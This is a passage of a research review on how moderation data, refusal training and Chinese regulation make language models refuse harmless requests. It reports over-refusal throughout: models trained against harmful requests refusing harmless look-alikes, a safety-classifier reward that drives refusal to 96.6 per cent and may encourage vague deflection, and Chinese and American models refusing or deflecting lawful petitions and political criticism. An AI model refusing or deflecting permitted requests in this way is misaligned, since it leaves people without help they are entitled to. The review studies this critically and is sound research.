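Chance in training can also decide whether a classifier removes a particular post. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same examples. They changed only the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting values of part of the model. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a publicly available one. At least two of these versions disagreed on 34 per cent of test texts. They also kept 16 versions of a second classifier, trained on data from Jigsaw, and at least two of those disagreed on 24 per cent of texts.

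Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin in a third of cases, which overstates the problem. Any disagreement among the 35 versions counts towards the 34 per cent, so the figure can only rise as researchers add versions. Two versions picked at random disagreed on about 8 per cent of texts. On texts that caused any disagreement, about 86 per cent of versions typically gave the same answer. The test texts were also unusually hard. On three of the four datasets, the public version was right only 58 to 68 per cent of the time, so everyday posts would probably cause less disagreement.

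The rate of disagreement varied with the type of text. Versions of the first classifier disagreed on about 35 per cent of texts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30 per cent of sexist ones. For the second classifier, disagreements were more than twice as common on racist texts as on sexist ones. Versions also disagreed more often on texts that had divided human annotators, although they hadn't been shown those divisions in training. But they disagreed on some texts the annotators had agreed on unanimously, so human inconsistency can't fully explain the disagreements.

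These classifiers learned from annotators' labels, but the random seed would also affect a classifier trained on a moderation log. Kim and colleagues trained one phrase-scoring model per subreddit, so any single score, such as 0.96 for "Asian man" in r/Games, may be partly due to chance in training. The finding about "mod" is more reliable because it appeared in many separately trained classifiers and matched a pattern in the data. Averaging several versions of a classifier would reduce the effect of the seed but preserve any habit the moderators shared.

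Models can also associate topics with harm without any training on a particular platform's removals. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose language models as moderators on comments that people had judged harmless. Roughly half of the comments that GPT-4o wrongly flagged contained no offensive terms, and GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged the comment "Yes you are." Adding a short cue about a topic changed how often the models raised false alarms. Larger models raised fewer of them, and the models in the study are now old. Still, a chatbot's caution about a topic is not by itself evidence that it learned this from a moderation log.

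### From predicting removals to refusing requests

None of these experiments trained a chatbot to refuse anything, and one result from Reddit suggests that doing so is quite different from predicting moderators' decisions. Kim and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 2, a classifier designed to check what users ask language models and what the models answer. When given the subreddit's name, it had an F1 of only 0.18. Its AUC was 0.41, so it tended to rate surviving comments as slightly more dangerous than removed ones. Reddit's moderators evidently remove much that the makers of chatbot safety tools don't want to block.

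A classifier trained on removals has to score every comment, and it has no other information about what is acceptable. A chat model has already learned a lot about harmless requests before being trained on a moderation log, so it might learn that moderators often remove comments about themselves without learning to refuse to write such comments. Or it might generalise further than the classifier did and refuse to help with any complaint about people in authority.

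Researchers could test whether training on moderators' decisions makes a chat model refuse to write neutral comments about moderators. They would take comments and removal decisions from one of the 16 subreddits whose classifiers flagged every neutral comment about a "mod", turn them into fine-tuning pairs, and train a chat model on them. They would train a second copy on the same comments with the removal labels shuffled, then ask both copies to write neutral comments about moderators. If the first copy refused much more often, and this held across several random seeds, the moderators' decisions would be the likely cause.

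## Experiments on how refusal training spreads to harmless requests

The experiments closest to the one just proposed train language models on toxicity ratings or on harmful requests written for the purpose, instead of on moderators' decisions. They test how labels affect what a language model writes. In most of them, training against harmful text also changes how the model handles harmless text that resembles it.

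### Removing toxic language from a model

Some of the earliest evidence comes from attempts to stop language models producing insults and slurs. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One fine-tuned the model on comments that annotators had labelled non-toxic. The other three steered or selected its output using a classifier or a second language model trained on the same kind of labels.

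The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. One detoxification method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity also rose disproportionately on African-American English, and stronger detoxification widened the gap between it and white-aligned English.

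Xu and colleagues blame the labels, because toxic comments often target minorities and annotators often misjudge African-American English. They didn't repeat the experiment with corrected labels to test this. However, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes an experiment in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect, so at least some of the bias comes from annotation.

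Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, filtered the training text instead. They scored a large collection of web pages for toxicity with Perspective, removed those above a cut-off and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest cut-off, 0.05, left 22 per cent of the pages. The model trained on those pages predicted text about as well as a model less than a third of its size trained on unfiltered text.

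Filtering again reduced performance more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about women. The unfiltered model also predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any other ethnic group tested, but filtering reduced performance on that text the most. Having less training text could explain a general decline, but not these differences between groups.

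After strong detoxification, human raters also disagreed with most of Perspective's high toxicity scores. The word "gay" appeared in 30 per cent of the strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5. A developer who kept filtering until these high scores disappeared would mostly be removing harmless text.

These models lost some of their ability to write about certain people, but they didn't learn to refuse requests. They are also old and small. More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists in newer systems, though the errors don't always go in the same direction. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often gave lower scores to text in African-American English. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators on five English dialects. One filter flagged too many harmless dialect prompts, while OpenAI's moderation service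 missed too many toxic ones.

### A moderation classifier as the reward

A classifier can influence refusals more directly if a developer uses its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The Chinese developer Qwen did this with its moderation classifier, Qwen3Guard, which it had trained on 1.19 million human-annotated and synthetic examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two versions of the experiment, both on the small chat model Qwen3-4B.

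In the simpler version, the chat model earned 1 point if the classifier judged its answer safe and nothing otherwise. All the training requests were harmful, and a refusal is nearly always safe, so no other kind of answer could score much better. The model's refusal rate rose from 12.9 to 96.6 per cent.

The test set contained 2,000 harmful requests and only 210 harmless ones, so most of those refusals were appropriate. But if the rate covers the whole set, the model refused about 2,135 requests. Even if it refused every harmful request, it must also have refused about 135 (64 per cent) of the harmless ones.

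The other version added a reward model that scored helpfulness. An answer normally received its helpfulness score, but a refusal could score no higher than −5 and an unsafe answer no higher than −10. The refusal rate fell to 5.3 per cent, below its starting level. One automatic judge still rated 98 per cent of answers safe. A stricter judge rated 86.5 per cent safe, compared with 99.7 per cent for the model that refused nearly everything.

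Penalising refusals clearly stopped the model from refusing everything. The published figures don't show how well the penalty dealt with over-refusal, because 5.3 per cent of the test set is about 117 requests, and anywhere from none to all of those could have been harmless.

The penalty also can't correct the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier wrongly treated notices of tenants' meetings as unsafe. Writing one would score at most −10, so the chat model would usually score higher by refusing. It might score higher still with a vague answer that the classifier labelled neither unsafe nor a refusal. Such a reward can therefore replace over-refusal with deflection, which is harder to measure.

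### The harmless parts of a harmful request

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of over-refusal in the training requests. One asked for the steps needed to force open an office's locked filing cabinet and steal confidential documents. Filing cabinets, documents and offices are harmless, and so is asking for steps, but fine-tuning pairs the whole request with a refusal.

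The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each request. The filing-cabinet request became one about opening a cabinet and retrieving documents legally and securely. They call these harmless versions refusal triggers and checked that GPT-4o would answer each one.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3-Uncensored, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that refuses very little, to minimise

α × (loss on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on helpful answers to harmless ones)

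The model trained only on refusals when α was 1, and most of the weight went to general harmless requests when α was 0.2. The researchers tested the model on the remnants and on three sets of rewordings, each further from the original than the last.

| Request | Refused before training (%) | Refused after training on refusals only (%) | Refused after training with general harmless data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
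| Harmless remnant | 3.6 | 100 | 71 |
| Same content in other words | 3.2 | 100 | 71 |
| One element may be missing | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64 |
| Several elements may be missing | 2.0 | 96 | 45 |

The 100 per cent figure is less informative than it looks, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything, and this one still refused 96 per cent of the loosest rewordings. The last column is better evidence that refusals spread through resemblance, since the rate fell from 71 to 45 per cent as the requests became less like the training examples. By the last step, the filing-cabinet request had become a general one about safely obtaining documents from an office.

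A second model, Llama 2, showed a similar decline after a variant of the training, refusing 67 per cent of the remnants and 32 per cent of the loosest rewordings. Part of that difference existed before the training, when Llama 2 refused 22 per cent of the remnants and 3 per cent of the loosest rewordings. Xue and colleagues also found that, in the model's internal representations, the ordinary chat requests it refused were closer to the remnants than those it answered.

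Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical explanation for this in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. Fine-tuning on a request x changes the model's parameters, which also changes its answers to other requests. The change in the probability of refusing another request x′ is roughly proportional to K(x′, x), a measure of how similarly the two requests affect the parameters. Lu and colleagues found that K was high between harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. K stayed high throughout fine-tuning, so training the model to refuse the harmful requests also made it more likely to refuse the harmless ones.

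How far refusal spreads depends heavily on the training recipe. Models that Lu and colleagues trained on 1,000 refusals and 20,000 general examples refused more than 20 per cent of the harmless look-alikes. That is far below the 71 per cent in the remnant experiment, although the two experiments used different models and test requests. The two larger models in Lu and colleagues' experiment refused more than 90 per cent of harmful requests.

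### Adding matched harmless examples

If a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble its training examples, a developer can add those requests to the training data with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues did this with 248 examples made from the remnants and compared the result with training on about 22,000 general examples from a public dataset called Alpaca. These are the results for Llama-3-Uncensored:

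| Test | Before training (%) | With about 22,000 general examples (%) | With 248 matched examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests refused** | | | |
| Koala (ordinary chat) | 5 | 57 | 21 |
| JBench-B (harmless counterparts of harmful requests) | 10 | 96 | 56 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0 | 96 | 1 |
| SQL-1K (database queries) | 0.8 | 99 | 5 |
| OrBench-H (difficult harmless look-alikes) | 17 | 99.9 | 59 |
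| **Harmful requests answered** | | | |
| SorryBench | 86 | 1.4 | 8 |
| JBench-H | 80 | 0 | 3 |
| HEx-PHI | 85 | 0 | 2 |

The matched examples reduced over-refusal on every test, with about one-ninetieth as much harmless data. But the model also became less safe, answering 8 per cent of the harmful requests in SorryBench instead of 1.4 per cent. With reinforcement learning in place of fine-tuning, it answered 25 per cent instead of 8 per cent.

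The paper overstates the benefit when it says the method reduces refusals of harmless requests to below their level before training. The table shows no such reduction for either model fine-tuned in this way. The best result is on school mathematics, where the refusal rate was zero both before and after training. In the experiments with other training methods, refusals did fall below their starting level in two cases. Llama 2's rate on JBench-B fell from 56 to 39 per cent. The other drop was on Koala, from 5 to 4.4 per cent, a difference of one question if that test has 180 questions, as the percentages suggest.

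The results for mathematics are hard to explain by resemblance to harmful requests. School arithmetic problems have little in common with a request to steal documents, yet Llama-3-Uncensored refused 96 per cent of them after training with the general examples. The other model in the comparison, a version of Qwen2.5, refused only 30 per cent. Xue and colleagues suggest that database terms such as "drop" and "inject" sound dangerous in other contexts, but this doesn't explain the arithmetic refusals. Training with the general examples may have damaged Llama-3-Uncensored more broadly, which would make the matched examples look better by comparison.

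A further test gives stronger evidence that closely matched examples are better at preventing over-refusal. When the researchers replaced the matched examples with rewordings that could omit one element, refusals on Koala rose from 21 to 55 per cent. With the loosest rewordings, refusals reached 60 per cent, about the same as with the general examples. But the share of harmful requests answered on SorryBench fell from 8 to about 4 per cent, so the closest matches also weakened the training against harmful requests the most.

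All of these rates come from a program that looks for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". It would miss deflections that don't use such phrases, so the true share of harmless requests that the models didn't help with could be higher.

Matched examples also left the model refusing more than half of the difficult look-alikes. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. Each training example changes the model's parameters in some direction. In Llama 2, the changes from harmful examples pointed in similar directions, so they added up, while those from harmless examples were more scattered.

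For a harmless look-alike x, Chen and colleagues define the model's preference for refusing as

m(x) = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | x)

A small training step on harmful examples increases m(x), which measures how strongly the model favors refusing x over helping, if the update is more similar to one that would teach the model to refuse x than to one that would teach it to help. This was typically the case in the experiments. Many harmful examples that move the model toward refusal can therefore outweigh the effect of a correctly labeled harmless look-alike.

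To fix this, they remove from each look-alike's push any part that lies along the main directions of the harmful examples. This improved on the second-best method by up to 14 per cent in reducing over-refusal, with no loss of safety. Other researchers use reinforcement learning. *SAVeR²* (2026) also uses harmless look-alikes, but rewards the model for reasoning that the request is harmless and then giving a useful answer. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains a small model to look for harmless readings of an ambiguous request, after finding that existing methods only partly solve the problem.

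### How the wording of a refusal matters

The answers in the training data also affect how far refusals spread. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided typical refusals into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons that follow it. They fine-tuned several models on the same 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary ones, changing only the answers to the harmful requests. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on harmless requests that sound dangerous (from XSTest) and on harmful requests (from MaliciousInstruct).

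| Answers to harmful requests in training | Harmless look-alikes answered (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44 | 4 |
| Stock refusal only | 48 | 2 |
| One of 15 varied refusals, with reasons | 55 | 2 |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 60 | 4 |
| Reasons only | 71 | 6 |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80 | 5 |

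Removing the stock refusal nearly doubled the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that the model answered. Safety declined only slightly, and the model answered between 2 and 4 per cent of the requests in AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, throughout. The other models showed the same pattern, including some with about 70 billion parameters. Cutting the reasons to one sentence preserved most of the improvement, so the improvement didn't depend on longer answers.

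The most revealing case is the polite opening "Thank you for asking!", which doesn't suggest danger but appeared in the training data only before reasons for not helping. The model probably learned to produce it whenever a request roughly resembled the harmful ones, and the rest of the refusal then followed. A model that has to begin with a reason must identify what the request is about before it starts its reply.

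Kim and Kim also tested whether a model could learn to associate a stock refusal with a single word. They trained a separate model for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In the training data for the "shoot" model, for example, only the answers to requests containing "shoot" began with a stock refusal, while all the others gave only reasons. The "shoot" model answered 72 per cent of harmless requests containing the word, such as requests about photography or football, compared with 88 per cent for a model trained without any stock refusals.

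Each of the five models did worse on its own word than the other four did, but the effect was less specific than Kim and Kim suggest. On harmless requests about money, the other four models all fell from 60 to 42 per cent, while the "money" model fell to 36 per cent. With 50 requests per word, that gap is only three requests. The experiment still suggests that a chat model can pick up cues as small as those that classifiers learned from Reddit removals.

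Kim and Kim's scoring of responses to harmless requests agreed well with human judgments and, unlike the keyword scoring in the remnant experiment, counted deflections and partial refusals as failures. However, a model trained only on reasons will often respond to a harmful request by explaining the dangers without saying that it won't help. That is a deflection by the definitions used here, so this training reduces over-refusal but loses some openness about what the model is declining to do.

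### Why moderation logs could make this worse

None of these experiments used a platform's moderation log, so what follows is an inference. In the remnant experiment, every request the model was trained to refuse was harmful, and it refused harmless requests only because they resembled those. A log also contains harmless items that moderators removed, such as peaceful protest posts. A model fine-tuned on it would learn directly to refuse some harmless requests, and would then refuse similar ones too.

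Matched harmless examples are also harder to find. The obvious source is similar posts that stayed up, but moderators never reviewed many of them. If the developer leaves these posts out and uses only removals and general chat data, they will have the same kind of mixture that led Llama-3-Uncensored to refuse 71 per cent of the remnants. Counting every surviving post as approved would include violations that moderators missed. The proportion of safe examples also affects classifiers. In preliminary tests for the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, doubling it made the classifier more lenient on borderline cases.

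The developer could instead have a language model remove the harmful part of each deleted post, as Xue and colleagues did with their requests. This would work for a post that advertised a meeting and threatened the landlord. The Mill Street notice contains nothing obviously harmful, so the language model would probably return it almost unchanged. The training set would then contain two nearly identical requests with opposite answers, and the developer would have to decide whether to trust the moderator's decision or the language model's output. Posts that come back almost unchanged would at least be worth checking for mistakes and hidden priorities.

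Removals in the Reddit logs also often lacked a reason. Without one, a developer will probably use a stock refusal, which made over-refusal worse in Kim and Kim's experiments. The developer could ask a language model to supply the reasons, but it would have to invent them for removals logged as "Other".

The effect in a commercial chatbot might be much smaller than in these experiments. Most of the models tested were small, and all were much weaker than current ones. A large developer would also mix any moderation log with far more data from other sources, and could test for over-refusal before release.

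The remnant experiment also suggests that the remedy needn't require many examples, since 248 made a large difference. A developer working from a log could ask moderators to review a few hundred posts that were left up, then use the ones they approve as harmless examples. A random sample would contain too few close matches, so the developer should choose the posts that most resemble the removed ones.

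## Audits of the refusals of deployed models

Outsiders can rarely inspect the data behind a commercial chatbot's refusals, so auditors start with the finished model. They ask it about the subjects of posts that moderators have removed elsewhere and count how often it refuses. If the refusals match the removals, the model and the moderators restrict the same subjects, but this doesn't show how the model came to do so.

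Chinese models are the obvious ones to audit because researchers know so much about what Chinese censors delete. But the results are harder to interpret because the Chinese government also regulates chatbots directly. A developer who has never seen a moderation log may still train a model not to discuss censored subjects because the rules require it.

### What Chinese regulators require

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) are the main rules for chatbots offered to the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued them in July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), and they took effect that August. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values". Banned content includes anything that incites subversion, harms the nation's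 image or undermines national unity and social stability. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain the model to correct the problem and report it to the authorities.

Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Official figures cited in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) show that 238 services completed this filing in 2024.

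TC260, the committee responsible for China's cybersecurity standards, set numerical requirements for these broad duties. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks, including eight about socialist values and nine about discrimination. Developers have to prepare the following materials and test their models with them.

| Material | Minimum size | Result needed |
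|---|---|---|
| Keywords for detecting forbidden content | 10,000 | None |
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers free of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% of a sample refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | No more than 5% of a sample refused |

The last group must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refuses everything political should fail. So, unlike a website in the simplest case of collateral censorship, a developer can also fail because its model refuses too much.

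The 5 per cent limit still allows a model to refuse a whole topic. Only 20 of the 500 questions have to concern the political system, so a model that refused all 20 and answered everything else would refuse 4 per cent of the questions and would normally pass. Deflections might not count against it either, because the test measures only refusals.

A national standard with the same title, issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. Its main text still requires at least 90 per cent of sampled answers to be free of the risks, but the pass rates for refusals appear only in an appendix marked "for reference". Under the main text, providers are also to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others. The standard's English translators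 think it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts.

The 2025 standard also suggests how to train a model to pass. Developers can use a bank of risky test questions to improve the model, then test it again. They can also fine-tune it on examples that annotators have labelled for safety. At least one other person must approve each example. A companion standard covers the labelling. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, translated a draft of it, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications*, and notes that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

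None of this requires a platform's records, although one clause in the TC260 document comes close to using past decisions. It bars developers from training on information that Chinese law requires platforms to block, so censors' decisions would determine what is left out of a model's training data. The training-data section of the 2025 standard drops the clause, although developers must still filter out illegal and "unhealthy" material.

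Some companies that helped draft the 2025 standard, including Baidu and the video platform Kuaishou, also moderate what their users post. They could easily look through the posts they have deleted for ideas when writing questions a model should refuse. There is no public evidence that any has done so.

### Asking models about censored events

Jennifer Pan, who co-wrote the deletion studies, worked with Xu to write 145 questions about Chinese politics for testing language models. Some were about events that the earlier research had found censored on social media. Others came from Human Rights Watch reports on China and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015.

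They put the questions to nine models, usually in 100 separate conversations each. These are the refusal rates for questions in Chinese:

| Model | Developed in | Tested in | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | 36 |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32 |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10 |
| Three GPT and two Llama 2 models | United States | 2023 or 2025 | 0 to 2.8 |

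Pan and Xu counted refusals by searching short answers for phrases such as "sorry" and "I am unable". The method agreed with human judgments more than 90 per cent of the time. But the phrases also included "I do not know", so some of the answers counted as refusals may have been admissions of ignorance.

The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after the researchers excluded refusals, and some answers were completely wrong. DeepSeek's were wrong about 22 per cent of the time, compared with between 6 and 10 per cent for the non-Chinese models. An audit that counted only refusals would miss problems in the answers themselves. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. Another answered a question about internet censorship by saying that the government manages the internet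 according to law.

In one apparent case of collateral suppression, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. Pan and Xu suggest that the reason may have been a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong, which a traveller could not have guessed from the refusal.

Pan and Xu considered whether ordinary differences between Chinese and American models could explain the results. If Chinese training text were the cause, the models should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. All of them did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models.

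They also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on which the two groups of models were much closer. A general lack of skill or money therefore probably doesn't explain the gap on the sensitive ones. This is weaker evidence against an effect of training data, because censorship removes text about sensitive subjects in particular, so a model trained on what remains would also do worst on those questions.

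ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect, which also suggests that regulation contributed to refusals. However, ChatGLM also came from an academic project, and one early model can't establish a trend. Pan and Xu consider regulation a likely factor but say their study doesn't show that it caused the refusals.

Most of the models in the study are now old. The study also doesn't show whether a model was trained on censors' deletions or on a regulator's list, because either would lead it to refuse questions about protests and dissidents.

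### Changing one part of a request

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models and looked for the pattern that the deletion studies had found, in which censors cared more about collective action than about criticism. They wrote 216 requests from an ordinary citizen on 18 topics, such as pensions, press registration and voter identification. Every request was for something lawful and nonviolent. Within a topic, the requests differed in three respects:

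| What changed | Versions |
|---|---|
| Place | China, a foreign democracy or invented towns |
| Collective-action potential | Organising other people, or research and writing done alone |
| Stance | Supporting or opposing the government |

For the minimum-wage topic, for example, the user lived in Guangzhou and Wuhan, in Lyon and Marseille, or in the fictional Riverton and Oakvale. Only the city names and the word for the government changed between these versions. The organising requests involved protests, petitions, boycotts, sit-ins, strikes or public meetings, and were the same length as the solo ones. A model's general caution therefore can't explain why it would refuse one version and accept another.

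The researchers tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and two small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Two AI reviewers labeled the answers, and their joint labels closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 480. The table shows how often each group refused the English requests.

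| Requests | Chinese models (%) | American models (%) | Small open-weight models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86 | 23 | 37 |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24 | 0 | 22 |
| Set in invented towns | 28 | 0.3 | 22 |
| Organising others | 60 | 15 | 49 |
| Working alone | 33 | 0.5 | 6 |

Changing a request's setting to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. Kimi, for instance, gave a detailed plan for a petition in Canada but declined to help with the same petition in China and directed the user to official channels. Results were similar for foreign and invented places, which rules out a reaction to place names in general.

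The Chinese models' refusal rate rose by 27 percentage points when a request involved organising and by 15 when it opposed the government. They refused 54 per cent of requests to organise in support of the government and 42 per cent of requests to oppose it individually. This is the clearest parallel with the deletion studies, in which censors also removed pro-government posts about protests.

Some of this effect might have come from a tendency to refuse requests about organising in general, so the researchers added 12 requests with no political content, such as one about a book drive for a public library. Organising raised the refusal rate for these by only 8 percentage points. With so few requests, that is a difference of about two answers, but it is far smaller than the political effect.

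None of the 31 risks in the Chinese standards obviously covers a lawful petition for a minimum-wage policy, so a refusal to help with one reflects a hidden priority or collateral suppression. It may reflect both if developers fear that any political gathering could later count as a threat to "social stability".

### Plain criticism

The models refused 42 per cent of solo requests opposing the government, whereas in the deletion studies Chinese censors had removed only about 10 per cent of critical posts on ordinary subjects such as corruption and food prices. The two figures measure different things, but the models seem much more restrictive than the censors were.

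The 42 per cent is also an average over all three kinds of place, so it does not show how the models treated criticism in China itself. The published totals imply that the four Chinese models refused at least 74 per cent of the solo requests that opposed the government there. They refused 248 of the 288 requests about China. Half of the 288 were requests to organise, so even if the models refused all 144 of those, they also refused at least 104 of the 144 solo requests. At most 51 of those 104 supported the government, because the models refused only 51 supportive solo requests across all the places combined. The other 53 or more were among the 72 solo requests that opposed the government.

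The same totals also weaken the comparison with censors. Liu and colleagues expected organising to matter most when the request was about China, since a protest in Lyon doesn't threaten the Chinese government. But the Chinese models refused at least 72 per cent of solo requests about China, so organising can have raised the refusal rate there by at most 28 percentage points. It raised the rate by at least 27 points in the other places. The rate for China had little room to rise, so a less extreme set of requests might show the expected difference.

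Liu and colleagues also checked whether the models could tell criticism from organising. They gave the Chinese models the same requests, in Chinese, and asked them to rate each request's potential for collective action instead of helping with it. Doubao refused to rate some of the requests. The other three models correctly labelled 95 per cent of the critical solo requests as not mobilising anyone.

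The models could therefore make the distinction when asked, yet they often refused both kinds of request. This pattern is consistent with the fine-tuning experiments, in which refusals spread to harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. A developer who trains a model to refuse requests to organise protests may also teach it to refuse requests that merely share their subject and vocabulary. The pattern is equally consistent with a developer deliberately training the model to refuse criticism.

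### Similar patterns in American models

American models also refused more requests about China and more requests to organise, although both effects were smaller overall. The American models matched the Chinese censors' pattern more closely than the Chinese models did. Of the 66 requests about China that the American models refused, at least 64 were requests to organise. They refused at least 44 per cent of requests to organise in China and no more than about 1 per cent of solo requests there.

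OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably did not all train their models on Chinese censors' decisions. Their models may instead have learned that organising a protest in China can be dangerous for the person asking. A model can refuse to help with collective action but tolerate criticism without having learned to do so from a censor, so this pattern alone is poor evidence that the model learned it from censors.

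A broader comparison between Chinese and American models was inconclusive. Liu and colleagues matched 58 politically harmful requests, such as requests for help manipulating an election, with 58 equally severe requests about other harms, such as computer crime. Chinese models refused more often than American ones, and this gap was 18 points larger for the political requests.

With only eight models, a gap of that size could easily be chance. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and 17 of them gave a difference at least as large. The difference also disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini, two permissive American models.

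### Refusing in English and deflecting in Chinese

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese on the Chinese models. Organising had almost the same effect as before, raising the refusal rate by 29 points. But the effect of setting a request in China fell from 62 points to about 20.

The models weren't necessarily more helpful in Chinese. They deflected 23 per cent of the political requests in that language, often by directing the user to official channels or giving heavily qualified help, compared with 2 per cent in English. Counting deflections as failures to help increased the effect of setting a request in China, but the effect was still smaller than in English. The Chinese results are also based on preliminary coding by the two AI reviewers.

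Chinese regulators' tests might encourage this behaviour. A developer has to make sure its model refuses fewer than 5 per cent of acceptable questions and keeps forbidden content out of its answers. A vague answer that mentions official channels satisfies both requirements. Developers probably also test more carefully in Chinese, the main language of their users and regulators. Nobody has shown that either factor explains the difference. Researchers could check by comparing versions of a model from before and after its developer prepared it for the tests.

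Part of the effect Liu and colleagues measured may also be unrelated to the models' own training. Some providers run a separate filter that blocks a request before the model can answer, and the researchers counted these blocks as refusals. Such a filter could be a moderation classifier trained on a platform's logs, even if the chat model never learned from them. But the small open-weight models also refused more requests about China, which suggests at least some of the effect can come from a model's parameters.

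The experiment shows that the Chinese models treat the same request differently depending on where it is set, but it can't separate three possible causes that the researchers name. Developers may make the models refuse too much because they fear legal penalties, the effects of general safety training may have spread to political requests, or the models may have absorbed political attitudes from their training text.

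### State media and missing text

Models can learn a government's priorities before any safety training begins. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public collection of web text used to train language models. They compared its Chinese-language documents with government-scripted newspaper articles and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

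The researchers found that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with this material. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would miss most of the copied text.

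To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an American model trained on little Chinese text, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, its answers about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

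Commercial models showed signs of the same influence. Human raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75 per cent of the time, but found no consistent difference for questions about other subjects. OpenAI is not subject to China's rules for domestic chatbots and had no obvious reason to train its model to flatter the Chinese government. The training text is a more plausible cause, but OpenAI doesn't publish it.

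Waight and colleagues measured how favourable answers were, not how often models refused, so their findings can explain why a model repeats the official view of Chinese democracy but don't directly explain why it would refuse to help with a petition. They also found that state media had the greatest effect on answers in Chinese. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, setting a request in China increased explicit refusals much more in English than in Chinese. If state-produced text were the main cause of those refusals, the increase should probably have been larger in Chinese.

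Censorship also keeps text out of training data. Pan and Xu argue that a state can influence models indirectly through the text available to developers, citing *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) by Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts. If censors delete most posts about a protest within a day, web crawlers will collect few of them. Moderators' decisions could then influence a model even if its developer never received a moderation log.

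A model trained on the remaining text should lack information about the protest, which is different from refusing to discuss it. It might answer "I don't know", or give a made-up answer like the one about Liu Xiaobo. Missing information can't explain Kimi's answer about the petition, because Kimi had just demonstrated the knowledge needed to organise one. The effects of missing text should be easiest to see in questions about particular events, such as those Pan and Xu asked, and hardest in requests for practical help.

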